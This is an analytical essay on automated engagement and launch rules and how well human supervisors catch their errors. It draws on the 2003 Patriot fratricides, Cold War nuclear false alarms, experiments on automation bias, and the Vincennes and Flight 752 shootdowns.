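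IFF should then have corrected the label. The battery sent a query and got no reply. Its equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They may have mattered less than that suggests, because the board thought the Tornado most likely failed to reply due to a power failure in its IFF, which could have disabled both modes.

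The crew did not know that their IFF was not working. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but certain power failures produced no warning. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew that believed its IFF was working would not use them. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission.

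The missing transponder reply probably affected both the computer's classification and the crew's judgement of it. The lack of a reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to identify a hostile missile, and when the query went unanswered, the crew had no reason to doubt the classification. The two checks looked separate but depended on one transponder, which makes this a common-cause failure.

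Some people had foreseen that a friendly aircraft might not reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had secured the support to fix it. People in the American forces knew that silence was weak evidence of hostility, but the classification criteria did not reflect this.

Other units might have supplied the missing information, but the battery was poorly connected. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly even though its IFF was not working. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness elsewhere. Patriot, Aegis and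 airborne radar aircraft lacked the links needed to share their tracks, although planners tended to assume that they did share them, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

The Tornado's route also put it in danger. The crew flew at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

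The last step was the decision to fire. The Ministry of Defence's summary reports that the crew had about one minute to decide and launched the missile, but it does not name the engagement mode. According to FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They followed the rules of engagement, which permitted them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real missile.

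In a statement to the British Parliament, the minister stressed that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004), and the evidence supports this. The rule was too broad, the Tornado's reply was missing, and the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes. The people who decided to fire had followed their orders. Someone else looking only at that display would probably have fired too, particularly after training to trust the system, though someone with more information about the situation might not have.

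Human approval therefore did not save the Tornado, but it might have saved the F/A-18. The battery that fired on the F/A-18 was in automatic mode and, according to Hawley, the officer who gave the order had meant only to ready the launchers.

It is less certain what the computer had detected. In Hawley's account, interference appeared on the screens as a ballistic missile, which would make this a case of corrupt data. The Defense Science Board's public summary suggests that Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile, which would mean that it mislabelled a real object. The full report is secret, and the board concedes in its summary that such incidents often leave too little data to establish their exact causes.

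In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board reports that the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site. The U.S. Army states that nobody was hurt. Poor identification was a problem across the whole coalition, not only in Patriot's software.

### What changed after 2003

The RAF's main remedies addressed the transponder failure. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF response with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. Either measure could have alerted the crew to the fault, allowing them to use the procedures for returning without IFF. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

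American changes are harder to assess from public sources. In December 2004 the U.S. Army reported that it had improved Patriot with new hardware, new software and revised procedures, but it gave no details that an outsider could check. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) mentions reports that the army was speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a new identification system.

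The Defense Science Board wanted a larger change. It judged that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, and it called for software, displays and training that gave operators more control. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. The board expected a successor called MEADS, with better links to other air defence systems, to fully replace Patriot by about 2015, but American forces were still using Patriot in 2026.

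Friendly fire has continued, though fixed rules are not always involved. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the mistake.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*). Officials did not name the weapon or the cause in their first statements, so those statements do not show whether an automatic rule, a person or a faulty identification system was responsible.

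## What would a fixed rule have done with false nuclear warnings?

A rule to launch nuclear missiles whenever a warning system reported an attack would have caused launches during at least four false alarms between 1960 and 1983. There is no public evidence that any country has used such a rule. In all four cases, people compared the report with other evidence and judged it false before anyone ordered a launch. Officials and researchers still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were.

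### From a warning to an order

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes in detail how American missile warning worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars later tracked the missile. Because the two measured different things, each could check the other. Officers assessed the results at several command posts, including NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

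The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based Soviet missiles, while the northern radars gave about 15. A 1960s radar network gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired from submarines off the coast.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on the basis of sensor data, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The missiles leave their silos before an attacker can destroy them, but nobody can recall them. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) could, by contrast, send up its bombers on a doubtful warning and recall them later. In the early 1960s, SAC could get every bomber on alert into the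 air in as little as 11 minutes.

Waiting for confirmation leaves a leader less time to decide. Suppose satellites detect a launch 30 minutes before impact, radars confirm it 15 minutes later, and officers need 8 minutes to assess the attack and carry out an order. A leader who acts on the satellites alone has 22 minutes to decide, and waiting for the radars cuts that to 7. The 8 minutes is an invented figure, but the result is close to the estimate of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

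By the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought this weakened an older safeguard, which required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

American officers dealt with possible attacks in a series of telephone conferences, each involving more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater give the numbers for the 18 months to the end of June 1980.

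| Type of conference | Number held |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

The result of a fixed rule would therefore have depended on its trigger. A rule to launch whenever officers met to discuss a possible threat would have called for 147 launches, or about eight a month. A rule to launch only after a threat assessment conference would have called for four, and a rule to launch only after a missile attack conference would have called for none.

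### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD. The radar had begun operating only days before. The US Air Force Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* attributes the alarm to the moon, which had risen into the radar's beams.

The radar's range was about 3,000 miles, and the moon is nearly 240,000 miles away. The computer probably misjudged the distance. An echo from 3,000 miles away returns in about 0.03 seconds, but one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then a radar has sent out many more pulses, and if its computer matches every echo to the latest pulse, it will place the moon far too close.

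The computer produced no predicted impact points, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The history does not record how long they took. The moon also moved too slowly to be a missile. It reached the radar's upper fan of beams 20 minutes after crossing the lower one, by which time a real missile would have been near its target.

*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) states that the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The Air Force history mentions only the alarm level. If the computer did give that figure, it could only have meant that the echoes closely matched what the designers expected from missiles. The figure could not have allowed for the moon, which the designers had not considered.

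Engineers then blocked moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Passing vehicles and test equipment caused electrical interference, and later the radars reported satellites and their fragments as threats. Each cause needed its own remedy. A rule that required both fans of beams to report would have rejected the interference, which appeared in only one fan, but it would still have accepted the moon and the satellites, which crossed both.

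### Test data on a live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. The simulation was hard to dismiss at a glance because it was designed to resemble a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the display showed an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles.

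*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within 60 seconds because they received some sensor data directly, not only through NORAD. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

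Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on whether the alarm also reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also reports preliminary launch warnings to missile crews. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the military's own reports, but he had reason to reassure the president.

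Engineers never established exactly how the test data reached the live system, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that they could not reproduce the failure. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) puts the cost of a separate test facility, built to prevent it from happening again, at $16 million.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. A faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD caused the false warning. To check its communication lines, NORAD continually sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

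SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post judged the data false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned.

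A fixed rule took effect on both days, though it governed bomber crews rather than missiles. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers "upon any indication" of a missile attack, so crews went to their aircraft and started the engines while the command posts were still checking the data. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on 6 June, confirms that some crews started their engines that afternoon.

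Hart and Goldwater considered the rule prudent because bombers had only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines did not commit them to a strike. SAC nevertheless changed it so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

Another automatic step on 3 June was harder to stop. The threat assessment conference led the US Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off as a precaution. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

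Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, describes one of the false alarms in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. An aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when the aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), Brzezinski planned to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation.

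The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call fits the June alarm, but Gates's account that exercise tapes were to blame fits the November one.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

The evidence for the Soviet alarm is weaker because it rests mainly on what Stanislav Petrov and other officers said after the Soviet Union collapsed. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. The usual explanation is that a satellite mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile motors.

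Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles would not yet have been in range. By his own account he decided within about five minutes and was far from certain. The alarm was confirmed to be false only later, when the radars still showed nothing.

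The alarm came three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 American review that concluded the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" in 1983.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has also questioned whether a satellite alarm alone could have led to a launch. Russia had an interest in making its controls look reliable, but the objection is reasonable because Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Even if he had reported the attack as real,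 a launch would have required his superiors and the Soviet leader to act on his report without confirmation from the radars.

His decision probably mattered, because it spared those leaders a few minutes in which they might have believed they were under attack, though nobody can know what they would have done. His reasoning was also partly a guess about American plans. A small first strike on Soviet command centres might have involved only a few missiles, and in that case his no-go would have been wrong.

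### What the rule would have done

The table compares a rule that acts on the warning centre's report with one that requires satellites and radars to agree.

| Alarm | Rule that acts on the report | Rule that requires satellites and radars to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Go | No-go, because no satellite confirmed it |
| Test data, 1979 | Go | No-go if it used the sensors' own data |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Go | No-go if it used the sensors' own data |
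| Sunlight, 1983 | Go | No-go, because no radar confirmed it |

In 1979 and 1980, the false data entered the warning system downstream of the sensors. A rule that took both satellite and radar data from NORAD's computers could therefore have received two matching reports of an attack that neither sensor had detected. This would have been a common-cause failure.

Different sensors can also agree on a real launch that is not an attack. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet exercise included the launch of four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One of them appeared at first to be heading for the United States, and NORAD called a threat assessment conference. Since the missiles were real, satellites and radars could both have reported them correctly. A rule would also have needed a condition about where the missiles were heading, and the early estimate of that was wrong. GAO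 warned that such alarms could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions."

A stricter rule would also risk failing to respond to a real attack. If the first warheads came from submarines and destroyed the radars, the radars could never confirm it. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern about people when they asked whether officers who had correctly dismissed the random numbers in June 1980 would have recognised a real attack that began with erroneous data.

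An American launch would have required duty officers, NORAD's commander, senior military leaders and the president all to treat the warning as real, so the counterfactual does not show that one alert officer was the only safeguard against nuclear war. A rule requiring a launch after any warning would have removed all of these people from the decision.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Huessy uses their findings in an opinion piece, *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. GAO was more worried, and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since bomber crews may react too early without anyone ordering an attack.

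Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarms could have ended worse during a crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The American checks worked in 1979 and 1980, when nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack, which is limited evidence of how they would work when people did expect one. Brzezinski's call also supports this concern, because he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back when he learned that the other systems showed nothing.

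### Perimeter

The closest thing to a fixed launch rule in public sources is Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the 1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and cut off their forces before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, calls Perimeter semi-automatic. Its reported conditions included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If these were met, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

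In this account, a crew receives the rule's "go" and must still act on it. There is therefore a human in the loop, but the crew would have no contact with their leaders and might know little about the war beyond the fact that the conditions had been met. Blair was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

None of the four false alarms would have met Perimeter's reported conditions, because there were no nuclear explosions and the leaders were still in contact with their forces. Perimeter could also have made Soviet leaders less tempted to launch on warning, since they had less reason to hurry if they expected retaliation to follow their deaths. It would have been vulnerable to other errors, for example if an accidental nuclear explosion had coincided with a communications failure.

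The evidence for these details is mostly second-hand. The National Security Archive writes that the system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that only Russian declassification can clarify how it developed. Public sources give a plausible outline of Perimeter, but they do not establish its exact trigger or how free the crew was to refuse.

### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, trace the promise to a document that France, Britain and the United States submitted during a 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

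The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists. It notes that all five major nuclear powers except Russia had made political statements of this kind. The participants found no agreed understanding of what human control means in practice. They also knew of no American guidance for judging where AI could safely be added to nuclear command systems. Those systems already include software based on fixed rules, which the United States uses to combine early-warning data from several command centres.

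The pledges rule out a "warning, therefore launch" rule, but they cover only the final decision. American and Soviet officers stayed in control during all four false alarms, and the pledges would not have prevented the moon echo, the leaked test data or the faulty chip. They would also allow a president to decide to launch because of a false report. Saltini and Pan add that there is no simple way to verify that a state is keeping its promise.

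### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose that nuclear powers also agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental launch, possibly less than 1 in 10 million per year. The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a reactor's chance of an accident releasing a large amount of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1 million per year. Each state would decide how to meet the launch limit, so the same limit could apply to old computers and new AI systems.

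To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree. It starts with a fault, such as false data about an attack, and gives a probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose false data appear three times a year. Automatic checks miss them once in 1,000 times, officers miss what remains once in 1,000 times, and leaders then order a launch once in 100 times. The annual risk is

3 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000003,

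or about 1 in 33 million, which is within the limit. Now suppose the officers rely on much the same data as the automatic checks, so they miss one in ten of the errors that get past the checks. The risk rises to about 1 in 330,000, which is 30 times the limit. All the probabilities are invented, and this is the main difficulty with the proposal, because a state would have little evidence for the real ones.

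No country has a long enough record to show from experience alone that the risk of an accidental launch is extremely low. If a country has gone 60 years without one, the usual statistical test (at 95 per cent confidence) still allows an annual risk of up to about 5 per cent. Showing that the annual risk is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without an accident. Analysts can instead measure how often parts fail and how often officers make mistakes in exercises, then combine these figures in a model, but they have to assume that the model is complete.

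NORAD's history gives reason to doubt that a fixed rule would have covered every cause of false warnings. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of how often its computers and communications equipment sent out false information, though its spokesmen estimated that it happened two or three times a year. An event tree drawn up in 1978 would have needed a branch for test data leaking into the live display. Engineers could not reproduce that failure even after it had happened.

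Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They write that such methods struggle with human and organisational failures, that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, and that even 1 in 10 million may be too high. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on pledges alone. This is a good reason to do the analysis, but a weaker reason to treat the result as proof of safety.

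A risk estimate is as hard to verify as a pledge. A reactor's owner has to satisfy a regulator who can demand its data, but a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to show a rival how its command system fails. It could report a risk of 1 in 20 million that no outsider could check. If risk estimates replaced the pledges, a state could also use one to justify an automatic launch rule. Keeping the pledges alongside the estimates would avoid this.

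The limit also covers only one of the two possible errors. A state could meet it by making any launch extremely slow and difficult, but its leaders might then fear that they could not respond to a real attack. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence would probably want to limit that risk too.

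## Can a human supervisor catch the rule's mistakes?

In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false reports of a nuclear attack because they had minutes to think and could look at sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. An air defence crew may have only seconds, and much of what it knows about a track comes from the computer whose output it has to check.

### What a supervisor needs

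In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for supervising an AI system effectively. The supervisor must be able to change what the system does, know enough to recognise a risk and respond to it, be able to carry out their own decision, and want to prevent the harm. The same conditions apply to supervising fixed rules. To meet them, an air defence crew mostly needs time, independent information, knowledge of how the rule works, and authority to overrule it.

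Time is often a supervisor's scarcest resource. According to Bode and Watts, several close-in weapons, including Goalkeeper and Crotale, take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. If an operator needs two seconds to notice a new symbol and one to press a button, three seconds remain to judge whether the symbol is right. If the judgment takes longer, the veto is as useless as what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to give a supervisor influence, such as a stop button that does not work.

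More time does not guarantee better checking, though. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give the example of the British Post Office in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers had plenty of time to question the software, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing.

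An operator checking the computer's label needs independent information, because rereading the speed and altitude that produced the label reveals little. A camera can provide it, as on Phalanx, if someone has time to look. Thales, which makes Crotale, says an operator can tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone with the system's infrared camera but not on the radar screen.

A supervisor who does not know what the rule does may also misread its effects. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max airliner to help prevent stalls, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could override MCAS, but American accident investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed they would.

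Aircraft makers disagree about whether pilots or software should have final authority. Airbus software sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's traditional design warns pilots but lets them exceed the limits. Kahn and colleagues judge that both approaches are safe if the maker applies them consistently and crews understand them. Giving a person final authority is therefore not always safer.

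The people with authority to approve firing can also be too distant to consult in time. After the second Patriot fratricide of 2003, Hawley reports, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so in his view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

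### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people catch a computer aid's mistakes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it, but the aid sometimes failed. When it did not announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about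 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

The students may still have been better off with the aid than without it, because a fairly reliable aid can reduce the total number of misses even if it makes people worse at catching the events it leaves out. Suppose people working alone miss 3 per cent of all events, while people with an aid respond to every event it announces and miss 41 per cent of the rest. The aid then reduces total misses as long as it leaves out less than about 7 per cent of events.

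Professional pilots made the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator in 1998, and the pilots missed roughly half of the automation failures that triggered no alert. The simulator also gave a false engine fire warning that the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who dealt with the warning shut down the engine, although the pilots also said that such a message alone was not enough to establish a fire. Most later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A pilot with such a memory would honestly report having checked, so there is reason to compare a crew's testimony with recorded data after an accident.

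In a later study by the same group, two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Training that warned participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is plausible because people can learn to question an instruction when it appears, but when an alert is missing, they have nothing to question. In another of the group's experiments, participants made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

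Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make their judgement worse before longer training improves it.

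None of these experiments reproduces a missile crew's work. The students were not career pilots, the survey participants faced no incoming missile, and the simulators produced failures far more often than a good air defence system should. Real failures are probably harder to catch because an operator may go years without seeing one. Sterz and colleagues describe the wider research on human oversight as mixed. People have caught some machine errors, but they have also accepted wrong outputs and overridden correct ones.

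### Hawley on Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, a commander at the Army's air defence centre, described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked Hawley's laboratory how the crew could be vigilant at the right moment.

Hawley answered that no crew could do this reliably. Automation changes an operator's job from controlling an engagement to watching a machine control it, and people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. When it does happen, they notice it late and need time to work out what is going on. Their skills also fade. Kahn and colleagues raise a similar concern about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who rarely had to fly without it, stalled the aircraft.

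Simulators can keep some skills fresh, but Hawley points out that the extreme situations in which a human supervisor is most needed are also the hardest to simulate.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army made Patriot crews' job harder by reducing their experience and training while encouraging them to trust the system without question. Its own inquiry into the 2003 fratricides criticised training based on "rote drills". Hawley argues that this made the operators brittle in the same way as the computer's algorithms, because they could deal only with what someone had prepared them for. If instructors write the drills around the same threats that engineers had in mind when they wrote the rule, an unforeseen input can cause both the rule and the operator supervising it to fail.

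American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and that officials have treated a "warm body" at the control station as sufficient. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and look for evidence against them. But by 2017 it had barely lengthened the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. During tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

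Much of this rests on Hawley's account alone, and he has reason to stress that he was right. He says he warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Still, his diagnosis agrees with the laboratory experiments, and he does not use it to argue against automation. He accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once has to let Patriot work almost alone, and that operators who trust it too little may fail to stop the missiles.

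### Patriot and Aegis compared

The US Army and Navy have given crews very different instructions for similar machines, Patriot and Aegis. Kahn and colleagues compare how the services used them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that fires without approval | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Preferred practice | Automatic by default, in 2002 guidance | Several trained sailors help identify a track |
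| Attitude in training | React quickly and trust the system | Expect equipment to fail |
| Accidents discussed | Fratricides in 2003 | Iran Air 655 in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine's decision, the Navy's favoured the human's, and both carried risks. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. We can therefore infer little from the engagement mode alone about how much checking took place.

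Their evidence for the Navy's scepticism is less convincing. They quote a 1991 training manual, which warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises them to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But the same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy." This instruction treats silence as evidence of hostility, as Patriot's criteria did in 2003. The manual also appeared three years after the Navy shot down Iran Air 655, so it cannot show what the crew had learned before the accident.

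The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of policy, because Patriot and Aegis crews face different threats in different surroundings. A handful of accidents over several decades is too few to show which service's approach is safer. The comparison does show that a force can choose how much its people check the software, even when that software offers much the same settings as another force's.

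### Iran Air 655: the display was right

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The attack on the USS Stark a year earlier had led the Navy to give captains more freedom to fire first. According to Bode and Watts's account, which draws on the Pentagon's investigation, the airliner appeared on radar at 10:47 and the decision to fire came at 10:51.

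The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent several radio warnings and took the silence as a further sign of hostility, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to those channels. Someone also told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing.

A change of track number probably explains the difference. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. Aegis then automatically switched it to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for the same aircraft. The number 4474 went to an American A-6 landing on a carrier. A sailor who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. Rogers did not know about the change. The officer responsible for air defence could have found the mistake by checking the display, but did not.

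The captain of the Sides had the same radar data and did not fire. He judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft, and his specialists recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. The Sides had no Aegis system, but it was also not in the gunfight. The captain's decision shows that a person could interpret the data correctly, but he might not have done so under attack.

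Kahn and colleagues present the accident as a case of bias against automation, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. Bode and Watts, citing the Pentagon's report, say Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft and left that to human judgement. This second account follows the official investigation more closely. The crew misreported a correct altitude, but if Bode and Watts are right, they did not reject a correct identification, because Aegis never made one.

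A fixed rule that took the altitude directly from the track would have avoided this mistake. Whether it would have held fire depends on the threat it was written for. The crew believed the aircraft was approaching at about 450 knots (230 metres per second), which is too slow to trigger a rule written for supersonic missiles. A rule written for attacking fighters might have fired, because the airliner was heading towards the ship and had not answered.

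The Pentagon investigation named stress as a probable factor. This was the first combat operation by an Aegis cruiser, and several senior members of the crew were reportedly uncomfortable with the computers. After seven years of research, the Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis display. The redesign could remove obvious traps like the reused number, but some human-factors specialists still doubted that even the best crew could handle so much data under stress.

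### Flight 752: the whole picture was wrong

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences expected retaliation. One commander said his forces "were totally prepared for a full-fledged war".

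Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, in its 2021 final report, traced the misidentification to a radar that the crew had not realigned after moving the battery. The display showed directions that were off by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's main airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required approval.

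Such an error is hard to see because it rotates the whole picture. Every object keeps its correct distance, speed and altitude, and only its direction is wrong. An aircraft 10 kilometres from the radar would appear about

2 × 10 × sin(107°/2) ≈ 16 kilometres

from its real position. Studying the track more carefully would not have helped the operator, because the track was consistent with itself. He needed a reference from outside the battery, such as another radar or the known position of an airport.

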